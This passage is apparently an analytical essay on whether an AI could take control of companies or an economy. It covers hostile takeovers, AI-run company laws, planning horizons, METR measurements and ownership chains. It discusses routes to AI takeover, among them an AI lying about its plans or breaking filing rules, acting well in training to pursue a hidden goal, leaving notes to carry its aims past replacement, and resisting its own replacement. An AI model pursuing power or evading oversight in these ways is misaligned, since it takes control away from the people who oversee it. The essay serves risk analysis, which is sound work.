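*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) bases this argument on the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Someone could form an LLC, adopt an agreement that commits it to act as software decides, and then leave. The software would not become a legal person, but the LLC could sign contracts, own property and hold shares in other companies, with no member left to overrule the software.

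Matthew Scherer, a critic of this argument, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, even if a literal reading of the law allowed it. Bayern replies that people once saw companies with a single owner as a loophole too, and that LLC laws deliberately give private agreements great weight. The arrangement would need to work in only one state, because other states generally accept the home state's rules on a company's internal affairs.

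A takeover bid wouldn't depend on whether an LLC can legally exist without members. One cooperating person is enough, as Bayern points out in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), because nobody disputes that an LLC can have a single member who lets software make the decisions. The main difference is that a member who stays can step in, and courts have someone to hold responsible.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. A company gives software an identity it can use to trade and build up wealth, and governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register. States also compete for company registrations, which discourages them from tightening their rules. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because there is nobody to arrest.

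Bayern notes that such a company would still have to obey regulations, and that a state could ask a court to dissolve it. Officials would first have to know which company to dissolve. This would be easier with a hostile bidder for a listed American company, because disclosure rules require it to identify itself. Banks must also check their customers' identities. LoPucki's concern therefore applies more to small private businesses than to public takeovers.

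### Laws for and against AI-run companies

*Human Indignity* predicted in 2018 that laws excluding AI from legal personhood were unlikely to pass, but Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee now have them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The article also counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Idaho passed its law first, and according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor was also worried about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves.

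Tennessee's law, which was enacted on 28 April 2026 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from its definition of "person". The law's sponsors complained in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs* (2026) that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. But AI Frontiers notes that the four laws don't address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons, and current law doesn't recognise them as persons anyway.

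Other bills would go further. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Bills before the Missouri House and the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers, and Missouri's would also bar them from owning or controlling property. Federal policy may discourage such laws. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling on states to stop regulating AI on their own.

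Delaware is considering the opposite approach, and it matters more for takeovers than Missouri or Ohio because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. A draft bill from June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", managed by an AI agent. The company would have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware company, and would have to keep a minimum amount of cash. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

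Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that such a company could own property and sign contracts. But it would be a poor vehicle for a hostile takeover. A state committee would first have to approve its business plan, normally within 30 days, and the member would have to show that it could shut the AI agent down. Delaware's secretary of state could order the company dissolved immediately if it acted outside its approved purpose or contrary to public policy. Each test could last at most 24 months, while replacing a staggered board can take 27 months.

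Under American disclosure rules, what a large shareholder has to report depends on whether it wants control, and software's intent is hard to establish. Delaware's draft also addresses this by presuming that an AI agent intended whatever a sensible person would have expected its actions to cause. A state law can't change the federal disclosure rules, but the SEC could adopt a similar presumption.

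The plan's best-known supporters are John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, who would chair the committee. Their Fortune commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), argues that a legal form would make an AI agent's conduct visible and traceable, and would give people someone to sue. This argument is harder to reconcile with the draft's secrecy rules, which would exempt many of the companies' records from Delaware's freedom of information law. On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

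Argentina is another example besides Delaware. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law in May that would create a category of company for AI-operated businesses.

### A company designed for AI managers

Peter Salib, Simon Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel propose a different kind of company in *How to Count AIs*. They start from the problem that it is hard to tell which AI did something. An AI agent can copy itself, split a job among the copies and then delete them, so a court may find nobody to hold responsible.

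The proposed "A-corp" would have AI managers and human owners, whose names would be on a public register. It would act only through a secure digital certificate. If an AI signed a contract without the certificate, the law would not treat the signing as an act of the A-corp. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as the power to spend up to $100. Courts wouldn't have to decide whether two copies were the same AI, because anything done with the certificate would count as the A-corp's act.

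The proposal relies on AIs needing money and computing power for almost any goal. An A-corp that broke the law could lose both in court, so its managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it. They would also have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. LoPucki is less optimistic about deterrence because software can't go to prison and might sacrifice one company for another. Both arguments seem right for different cases, because a bidder that has put $10 billion into a target has much more to lose than a company with almost no assets.

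An AI bidder would be easier to trace through an A-corp than through an ordinary LLC, since many states let people form an LLC without disclosing its owners. But A-corps would also give AIs an approved way to hold property. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans on AI personhood, accepts that legal rights could help an AI accumulate wealth and power, although it says a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without them.

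### Sellers, voters and regulators

Shareholders who sell for cash have little financial reason to care whether the buyer is an AI. They would care more if the bidder paid with its own shares, as UniCredit did, because they would then own part of a company that the AI ran.

Being better at running companies would not necessarily help an AI buy them cheaply, because of the free-rider problem. If small shareholders expected an AI to take control and raise a share's value from $100 to $200, they would hold out for close to $200.

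Some of the voters in a proxy fight may also rely on AI, as JPMorgan does with its voting platform. If the AI only summarises each side's case, the bidder still has to persuade a person. If the fund manager lets the AI decide how to vote, the bidder needs an argument the software accepts, and the same argument might work at every fund using similar software. But the software could also check a bidder's claims against years of company filings, which few human voters have time to do.

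An AI that won the vote still couldn't join the board of a Delaware corporation, because directors must be human. Those directors owe their duties to the company rather than to whoever nominated them. At Airgas, the three directors Air Products had nominated joined the rest of the board in rejecting its offer. An AI could choose people it expected to agree with it, but it couldn't be sure they would.

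Regulators might be easier or harder on an AI, depending on what they review. A bidder that owns no competing business raises few competition concerns, so an AI buying its first company might face only the initial 15-day antitrust wait for a cash tender offer. Officials have more room to consider the buyer itself when they review national security or bank ownership. Japan's government blocked MBK's purchase of Makino on national security grounds, and a government that distrusted AI could probably block a bid on similar grounds.

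According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has said that AI agents could be used to buy companies but probably couldn't form an LLC on their own, because Delaware's procedures require people to take part at several points.

### What AI agents can already do in business

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do freelance projects that companies paid people to do. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

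The best score on the index has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best model still falls short on most projects. This would be a serious weakness in a takeover, where a wrong number in an offer document can lead to a lawsuit. An AI could reduce the risk by checking its work or hiring people to check it. The index is also weak evidence of how well an AI would bargain with an opponent, because freelance clients, unlike a hostile target's board, want the project to succeed.

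Trials in which an AI runs a whole business come closer to testing corporate control. Quinn reports that at Andon Market, a small shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock, sets prices and hires employees. This shows that people will work for an AI manager and that an agent can handle the daily decisions of a small shop. But Luna didn't have to win control of the shop from anyone, because its creators set up the business to find out how much an AI could manage.

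### Which delays faster work would shorten

An AI could save the most time on research, drafting and valuation. For many other steps, the wait does not depend on how fast the bidder works. The table uses typical or example times from earlier sections and assumes that only the bidder gets faster.

| Step | Time now | With much faster work |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive talks in a friendly deal | 51 days on average in 2025 | Shorter if the target cooperates |
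| Producing documents for a merger review | Four months in the earlier example | Perhaps a week |
| Minimum period of a hostile tender offer | 20 business days | Unchanged |
| First antitrust wait for a cash tender offer | 15 days | Unchanged |
| Replacing most of an ordinary board at annual meetings | 3 to 15 months | Unchanged |
| Replacing most of a staggered board | 15 to 27 months | Unchanged |
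| Merger lawsuit that reaches a decision | 204 days on average in 2025 | Mostly unchanged |

Speed could help most in merger review. If the bidder in the earlier example used an AI to produce its documents in a week, the last waiting period would end on 2 April instead of 26 July, cutting the wait from almost five months to about one.

The bidder would probably not save all of that time. Officials would have only ten days to read the bidder's documents, and if they weren't ready, they could ask for more time or sue to block the deal. An authority that used AI to read the documents could decide sooner, but the saving would then depend on how the authority worked.

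Faster work would have helped Air Products very little while it waited for Airgas's annual meeting, because preparing its campaign in an afternoon would not have changed the meeting's date. Speed can, however, help a bidder meet a nomination deadline.

Bargaining falls between these cases. An AI could answer a counteroffer within minutes, but Warner's directors took nine days to reject Paramount's first public bid and would probably not have hurried for a faster bidder. If the target also had AI, it could look for a white knight or draft a better plan more quickly, reducing the bidder's advantage.

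An AI might gain more from running several contests at once. In Betton and colleagues' data, the first bidder won 34% of hostile contests. If an AI made five hostile bids with the same chance of success and the outcomes were independent, it would have an 87% chance of winning at least one. Each contest would still take just as long, and the AI would need enough money to complete every successful bid. Regulators and boards would also become more suspicious if they noticed that the same AI was behind all five. A human investor can already hire more teams, so the AI's advantage comes from running many campaigns cheaply and coordinating them well.

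### Why an AI might not be able to ignore the rules

An AI determined to gain control might break the rules instead of waiting. It could miss a filing deadline, as Musk did when buying Twitter shares, or lie about its plans. This might save it time or money, but the legal rights a bidder gains from a successful takeover are worth something only if other people recognise them.

A share is useful to a bidder because the company's register and the brokers' records show who owns it and courts enforce the owner's rights. If a court orders a company not to count certain votes, the directors elected with those votes may lose their authority. Banks and employees would then have good reason to refuse those directors' instructions. An AI might be very good at planning a takeover and still have no way to make a bank accept the signature of a director whom a court had removed.

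Some laws take votes away from shareholders who break the rules. Germany's Securities Trading Act generally suspends the rights attached to shares while their holder has failed to make a required disclosure. Regulators can also freeze assets, and courts can order a shareholder to sell. LoPucki worries that a company controlled by software could move its registration to another country to escape regulation. But this would not move the target company, and Delaware treats shares in its corporations as property located in Delaware, wherever their owner is based.

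If the AI broke the rules, it could also alienate people who might have accepted its bid. A shareholder who only wanted a good price might worry that the payment would not arrive, and lenders could withdraw.

This reply to the objection is weaker when the penalty is small and the bidder keeps what it gained. Musk kept Twitter and paid a small fraction of what the SEC said he had saved by filing late. An AI that expected similar treatment would have little reason to file on time.

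It also fails if the AI needs control only briefly. A court can cancel an election, but it may not be able to recover money the company has already spent or secrets it has given away. To enforce a rule, officials must also know that it has been broken and who is responsible. LoPucki describes this problem, and A-corps are meant to solve it. Even when officials know, they might not act if their government benefits from the AI or depends on it.

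In the most extreme case, an AI would be powerful enough to ignore courts. It might then take over factories or data centres directly, and it would not need to buy shares or win votes. Hostile takeovers are little help in understanding that kind of AI, or one that gains control because managers gradually hand decisions to it. The second kind may not have to break any rules.

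## How far ahead an AI would have to plan

A hostile bidder spends money, reveals its intentions and makes enemies long before it controls anything. This suggests an argument about which AI systems would ever start such a contest:

1. Gaining control takes months or years.
2. The early steps cost something, and they pay only if later steps succeed.
3. So an AI would begin only if it gave weight to distant results, and it would finish only if it kept the same aim in the meantime.

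The claim about months or years holds up well for contested bids. Eight well-known contests lasted a median of a little over ten months from the public bid, and faster work would not have moved most of the important dates. The claim is wrong for uncontested bids, because a willing board can hand over control much sooner. The rest of the argument needs more care, partly because "long-term planning" can mean several things.

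### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | Meaning | In Paramount's bid for Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Days from the first move to control | 387 from the first private offer |
| Working time | Hours of effort the bid takes | Unknown, and spread over many bankers, lawyers and executives |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead results guide what the bidder does now | At least until closing, and probably years beyond |
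| Persistence of aim | How long the bidder keeps pursuing the same thing | Almost 13 months, through repeated refusals |

How long an agent works on a task, how far ahead it thinks, and how long its arrangements last can vary independently. Writing a will takes an afternoon, but the writer is thinking about events decades away. A standing order that saves $50 a month can run for 30 years without anyone planning anything after the first day. An AI might work on a difficult program for hours and give no weight to what happens after it hands the program over.

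Keeping the same aim over time is a particular problem for AI systems because a model may start each session with no memory of the last one. Its aim then has to come from its training, its instructions or notes left by an earlier session. An aim from training is present in every copy of the model, but one stored only in a file is lost if somebody deletes the file.

### How much patience a bid requires

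Suppose an AI can pay 30 now for a 50% chance of control, and control would be worth 100 to it. The gain averages 50, so an AI that didn't mind waiting would pay. An AI that did mind would count a later gain for less. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a gain one month away counts for 95% as much as the same gain today, and a gain two months away for 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If d is the discount factor and n is the number of months until the gain arrives, the bid is worth making when

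0.5 × 100 × dⁿ ≥ 30,

so dⁿ must be at least 0.6. After ten months this requires a discount factor of at least about 0.95, and after 24 months about 0.98. The table also shows what happens if the odds are worse or failure is costly.

| Bid | Lowest factor, 10 months | Lowest factor, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning | 0.950 | 0.979 |
| 50% chance, and failure costs another 20 | 0.972 | 0.988 |
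| 34% chance of winning | 0.988 | 0.995 |

Businesses are often this patient. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992. That is high enough for every bid in the table except the one that takes 24 months and has a 34% chance of success, which is the success rate of first bidders in American hostile contests. At 0.95, a result a year away still counts for slightly more than half as much as an immediate one. An AI with a factor of 0.9 would make the first bid only if it could win in less than five months.

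The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI has reason to seek power only if its goals extend far enough into the future for it to both win power and use it. An AI whose only goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer. Similarly, a corporate bidder that needs ten months to win a company and another 14 to benefit from it has to plan 24 months ahead.

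Carlsmith also argues that when success is far from certain, a lot depends on how bad failure would be for the AI and how well it could do without seizing power. In the example, if people responded to a failed bid with restrictions that left the AI worse off by more than 40, no amount of patience would make the bid worthwhile.

The example requires too much patience, because bidders don't usually pay everything on the first day. If the AI paid 3 at the start of each month for ten months, a factor of about 0.92 would be enough. Spreading the cost makes a long contest more attractive to an impatient bidder, but the bidder must still care about results most of a year away.

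### Steps that pay for themselves

The argument's weakest claim is that early steps are profitable only if later ones succeed. An AI that manages a fund might buy 5% of a company because the shares look cheap, knowing it can sell them at a profit if someone else bids. It might then press managers to drop a wasteful project, which could raise the share price within days. It might also accept a board seat in a settlement. If each step soon earns more than it costs, an AI that looks only 30 days ahead might take all of them. It could end up with substantial influence over the company without having planned to.

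Carlsmith also allows that some AI takeovers might begin with systems that want only somewhat more money or freedom, although he expects the systems to aim directly at takeover at some point.

In a contested bid, however, the bidder must sometimes pay before it benefits. One example is the company with a million shares at $100 each, which a bidder could make worth $140 a share. A 10% toehold costs $10 million, and the bidder can resell it. It then needs about 400,000 more shares for a majority. If it pays $140 for each, it spends $16 million more than they were worth before the bid, and it recovers that money only by improving the company.

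An AI that planned only 30 days ahead would probably leave the contest at this point. If a rival offered $130 a share, the AI could sell its toehold for an immediate profit of $3 million, while outbidding the rival would earn it nothing for months. Resale value makes a toehold attractive to a short-sighted buyer, but it also gives the buyer a reason to stop before gaining control.

An AI that cared only about this month's share price would have little reason to start a two-year contest for a company, because a bidder's shares usually move little when it announces a hostile bid. If they rose sharply instead, the AI would have a reason to bid, since share prices reflect what investors expect later. Netflix's shares rose when it gave up on Warner, so an AI trying to raise that day's price would have given up too.

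Someone else could also do the long-range planning. An investor with a five-year plan could give an AI one short job after another, such as valuing a target or drafting a letter to shareholders, and the AI would not need to care whether the takeover succeeded. That would be the investor's takeover rather than the AI's. But an AI that planned further ahead could take the investor's place and use other AI systems in the same way, so limiting most systems to short-term planning would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

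### Where a long planning horizon could come from

The simplest possibility is that people would design the AI to plan ahead. A company that wants an AI to make money over the next year needs a system that takes into account results a year away. Carlsmith considers this one of the less clear steps in the usual case for AI risk, because it supports planning about as far ahead as the job lasts, not concern for the whole future. But planning a year or two ahead may be enough for a hostile takeover.

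An AI could also develop a long planning horizon by accident. Developers often train AI systems in episodes, which are stretches of activity whose results the training process rewards or penalises. Carlsmith is concerned about goals that reach beyond the episode. An AI rewarded for helping a business might learn to want good results on its current task, or it might learn to want the business to prosper, a goal with no end date. Both goals could earn the same rewards during training, so the rewards alone would not favour either. An AI with the longer goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later.

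Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think long-term goals are less likely to emerge from short-term training. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, and that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it and collect easy rewards from then on. They don't expect it to do this, because its training rewarded each task separately and never the total. They note that GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word, could have made its later predictions easier by repeating "blah" endlessly, but it didn't.

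A hostile bid requires the same kind of sacrifice as the faulty test, so there is good reason to doubt that ordinary training on short tasks would produce an AI patient enough to make one. Barak and Edelman accept that such training could do so for subtle reasons. They mainly argue against a stronger claim, that every powerful AI in several important fields would have long-term goals, but a single AI with such goals would be enough to start a hostile bid.

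The example of GPT-3 is also less reassuring for agents that companies train on longer jobs. If training rewards an agent for the result of a week's work, the agent has a reason to accept losses on Monday for a better result on Friday. Carlsmith and the two sceptics disagree about whether it would also accept losses this week for a gain next year, and GPT-3's behaviour doesn't settle that question.

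### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how far ahead a model can plan. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

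The 27 hours are working time, whereas the ten months of a contest are calendar time. Most of a ten-month contest is waiting, during which a bidder may have little to do. Converting the ten months at METR's figure of 167 working hours a month gives 1,670 hours, which models would reach in about 21 months at the current rate, but this counts the waiting as work.

The 27 hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long a model can run on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The measure covers only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

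By that standard, much of a takeover is a collection of shorter tasks. A team can value the target, draft the offer and prepare regulatory filings largely in parallel. Linking these tasks is harder. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Paramount's bid was somewhat similar, since Paramount learned from each refusal which objection to address next.

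A takeover bid with many essential parts requires high reliability on each one. If a bid had 20 such parts and an AI got each one right half the time, it would complete them all about once in a million attempts. With 98% reliability on each part, it would succeed 67% of the time. An AI could improve its odds by checking its work, but some mistakes, such as a misleading statement to shareholders, are hard to take back. METR (2026) notes that some critical tasks whose results are hard to check are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

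The time horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

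Doublings in the length of task an AI can complete also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

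AI agents do considerably worse on real work than an extrapolation from METR's results suggests. The extrapolation implies that agents can complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which is about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the 27-hour figure directly, since the extrapolation relies on a separate index of AI ability, but the gap is too large to ignore. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

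Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show an AI's planning horizon. A model could finish a 27-hour task without having any goals beyond it, or it could have goals for ten years ahead but be too unreliable to do much to achieve them.

### Would AI be good at long-range strategy?

Skill still affects whether an AI would start a long plan, because better odds make a long wait more worthwhile. Barak and Edelman argue that AI's advantage over people shrinks as plans get longer. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model is much better than a simple one for the next few days but loses most of its advantage further ahead. Companies and countries are similarly hard to predict, because small events and other people's choices can change the outcome.

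One thought experiment compares two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Its proponents expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would increase revenue or market share, and people can check whether it did. If an AI chief executive had a strategy too complicated to explain, the board would have to trust it blindly, and the proponents doubt that a sensible board would.

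They also cite cognitive tests of Swedish men, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large companies about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that leading a company takes more than the skills such tests measure. The comparison is weak evidence about AI, because we can't infer from a small difference between two groups of people how useful abilities far beyond the human range would be.

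The essay describes reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, as having had little success outside games and other simple settings. That description is out of date, because the method has since produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

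Long contests are especially hard to learn from. Suppose each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of 100-step attempts would reach the end and show whether the plan worked, but only about one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 steps would. Barak and Edelman use similar reasoning to argue that the training signal may fade exponentially as plans get longer. Rewards for intermediate progress would help, but someone would have to know what counted as progress. A real takeover would also take about ten months to produce a final result, and the AI couldn't go back and try a different offer.

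However, a hostile bidder may not need to see far ahead. When Paramount first approached Warner in September 2025, it didn't need to predict that Warner would sign with Netflix, or which objections the board would raise. It won by keeping the same aim and changing its terms as it learned more. The unpredictability of business is a strong argument against plans that depend on guessing every reply in advance, but a weaker one against a bidder that pursues the same company for a year and revises everything else. The target can adapt too, with help from its own AI advisers, so persistence alone wouldn't give an AI bidder much of an advantage.

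### When a newer model is on the way

Even a patient, capable AI could expect a newer model to replace it before the contest ended. METR's records include three successive versions of Claude Opus, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, between December 2025 and May 2026, so a ten-month contest could easily outlast several versions.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance each month of being replaced by a model with different aims. Its chance of lasting ten months is 35%. If it can benefit only from a contest it finishes itself, the risk of replacement has the same effect as a monthly discount factor of 0.9, even if the AI is otherwise perfectly patient. The bid that costs 30 and was worth 50 on average is now worth about 17, so the AI has no reason to start.

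The AI might instead look for a faster route. If it found a two-month route with a 40% chance of success, that route would be worth about 32 after allowing for replacement, slightly more than it cost. The AI would choose it over the ten-month route despite the worse odds. Hostile bids for large companies rarely finish in two months, so the AI might look for a board willing to make a friendly deal, break the rules, or try to delay its own replacement. Replacing models often would therefore discourage long contests, but it could make some systems more reckless.

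An AI that expected its successor to share its aim would have less reason to hurry. It might prefer to wait, since a more capable model would have a better chance of achieving it. Companies also pursue aims that outlast their leaders. UniCredit was interested in Commerzbank years before Andrea Orcel became UniCredit's chief executive and carried out the takeover.

An AI's aim could survive in a similar way if developers trained the next model on much the same data and rewards, or if the old model left notes that the new one read and followed. Developers can search for such notes and delete them, but an aim that both models had acquired in training would be much harder to find and remove.

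## From control of one company to control of an economy

A hostile takeover ends when the bidder's candidates hold a majority of the board. Control of an economy has no equivalent endpoint, because no single vote decides it and no share register lists who has it. The state also keeps authority over every company and can tax it, break it up or change the laws it depends on.

An AI that had taken over one company would have to take over many more to control an economy. First bidders succeed in 34% of American hostile contests, so at that rate the AI would need about 29 bids to win ten companies. If each contest lasted ten months and the AI fought them one at a time, this would take about 24 years. Fighting them all at once would be quicker, but the AI would need enough money to fund every bid simultaneously.

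### How a chain of companies stretches the money

Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. The investor chooses A's directors, who decide how A votes its shares in B, and B's directors decide how B votes its shares in C. The investor therefore controls C, but its share of C's value is only

0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. If C is worth $100 billion, and A and B have no debts and own nothing except their stakes, control costs much less at the top of the chain than at the bottom:

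| Company | Value of the whole company | Cost of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| C | $100 billion | $51 billion |
| B | $51 billion | $26 billion |
| A | $26 billion | $13.3 billion |

The investor pays $13.3 billion, and the other shareholders of the three companies supply the remaining $86.7 billion. Each extra level cuts the investor's cost roughly in half. If turnout is so low that 30% is enough for control, three levels reduce the cost to $2.7 billion.

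An investor that built this chain through hostile bids would have to win three contests. It would be easier to found A and B, sell 49% of each to the public, and use the money to bid for C. But the public might want a discount if they expect the investor to profit at their expense. The investor bears only 13 cents of the loss when it takes a dollar out of C, so it could gain by making C overpay a supplier that the investor owns outright, although courts can punish this.

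### A map of who owns the largest companies

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced such chains of ownership across the world. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations, roughly those that owned at least 10% of companies in more than one country, from a 2007 database of about 37 million companies and people. They then followed every recorded ownership link up to the shareholders and down to the subsidiaries, which produced a network of about 600,000 members and a million links.

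Their main measure treats a shareholder with more than half of a company as controlling all of its revenue, and the other shareholders as controlling none. Control also passes up the chain, so the investor in the example would be counted as controlling the full revenue of A, B and C.

Measuring control becomes difficult when companies own shares in each other, because a simple formula counts the same control again each time it follows the circle of ownership. In an example with six companies worth 6 in total, the formula put the value controlled by one company at 54. Removing the links that led back to that company reduced the figure to 3.7.

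They found that 737 shareholders controlled 80% of the transnational corporations' revenue. The network had a central core of about 1,300 companies that owned about three quarters of one another's shares. Within this core, 147 companies, most of them banks, insurers or fund managers, controlled almost 40% of the revenue. When the researchers divided control in proportion to shareholdings instead of by majority rule, the number of shareholders needed to reach 80% rose only to 763.

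The study measures control through shares in other transnational corporations, which is narrower than the newspaper claim that 147 companies ruled the world. It gives Walmart no control, despite its enormous revenue, because Walmart owned no such shares. A high rank also didn't make a company secure or its acquisitions quick. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th and went bankrupt the following year. UniCredit ranked 43rd and has since spent more than two years pursuing a single German bank.

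A more serious criticism is that many of these companies held the shares for other people. Faust (2014), in *„Global Corporate Control“?*, objects that the study credits banks with shares that their fund-management subsidiaries hold for clients. The bank earns fees on these shares, but the clients own them and would keep them if the bank failed. Faust notes that Barclays, which ranked first, owned the largest bank-owned fund manager at the time and sold it to BlackRock in 2009. The Depository Trust Company ranked 39th, although its business is to keep shares in custody for banks and brokers.

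Fund managers make a similar argument about themselves. Mallow (2019), in *Asset Management, Index Funds, and Theories of Corporate Control*, argues that they act for their clients, own minority stakes and don't vote as a group. Mallow was a vice chairman of BlackRock, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but he gives some evidence. In 2019, for example, Vanguard decided to hand roughly 14% of its votes to outside managers.

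Shenkar, Heemskerk and Fichtner (2017) reply that control depends on who can vote or sell the shares, not on who receives the profits. US disclosure law defines a beneficial owner the same way. Having many votes is still far from using them together, and Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown the core acting as a bloc.

A stake far below half can still be decisive. Suppose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company. Any two of them form a majority, so the holder of 2% has as much power to decide a vote as either of the others. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, 2026) uses measures based on this idea to study UniCredit and the energy company Enel, and concludes that control of such companies rarely lies with the ultimate owners alone, and that a few connected financial firms share it.

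An AI might find it easier to imitate a fund manager than to build a chain of companies. The investor at the top of the chain needs 13% of C's value, while a fund manager can vote clients' shares without owning any. An AI that invested well for thousands of clients could end up voting large stakes in many companies. But clients could withdraw their money, so the AI would keep those votes only while its clients were satisfied or not paying attention.

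### Why resistance grows with size

An investor with no other businesses can usually buy a manufacturer without raising competition concerns. If it then bids for the manufacturer's main rival, the authorities may block the deal. The investor could avoid much of this scrutiny by buying one company in each of ten unrelated industries. Competition law therefore does more to prevent control of a single industry than control of a modest part of every industry.

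Other reviews depend more on who the buyer is. Governments can block foreign buyers on national security grounds, as Japan did when MBK tried to buy Makino, and bank supervisors must approve large stakes in banks. A government that let an AI-run fund buy one maker of machine tools might examine the fund's fifth purchase much more closely. A government that can't veto a bid can still make it slower and more expensive, as Germany's did with UniCredit.

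Governments can also write new rules, as Congress and Indiana did in response to earlier takeovers, and an AI visibly buying up an economy would give legislators a strong reason to do so again. The AI would therefore do better to stay useful and inconspicuous, or to make the government depend on it before anyone objected.

### Control that nobody has to win

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI trying to take it. Today's economy serves people largely because companies depend on them as workers and customers. In the US, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

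AI would also make more of the decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring, because companies that refused to delegate them could go out of business. Suppose every company in an industry sells its product for $100 and spends $96 making it. Letting AI run the operation cuts the cost by 5%, to $91.20. If competitors pass on the saving and charge $95.20, a company that keeps people in charge and matches that price loses 80 cents on every sale.

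Hostile takeovers could speed up delegation to AI. A company whose managers refuse to delegate is worth more to a bidder who would, so the bidder can offer shareholders a premium and replace the managers. The bidder might be an ordinary investment fund that wants to give AI power only over costs.

Delegation, however, has little in common with a takeover. Nobody has to be seeking control, so there is no bidder to disclose its plans. A company might let AI set its prices in March, choose its suppliers in June and plan its investments a year later without crossing any threshold that creates a legal obligation. The board approves a software contract rather than receiving a takeover offer it could reject, and each later step looks like an ordinary saving. The employees who could run the company without AI may have left before the directors ask who is running it.

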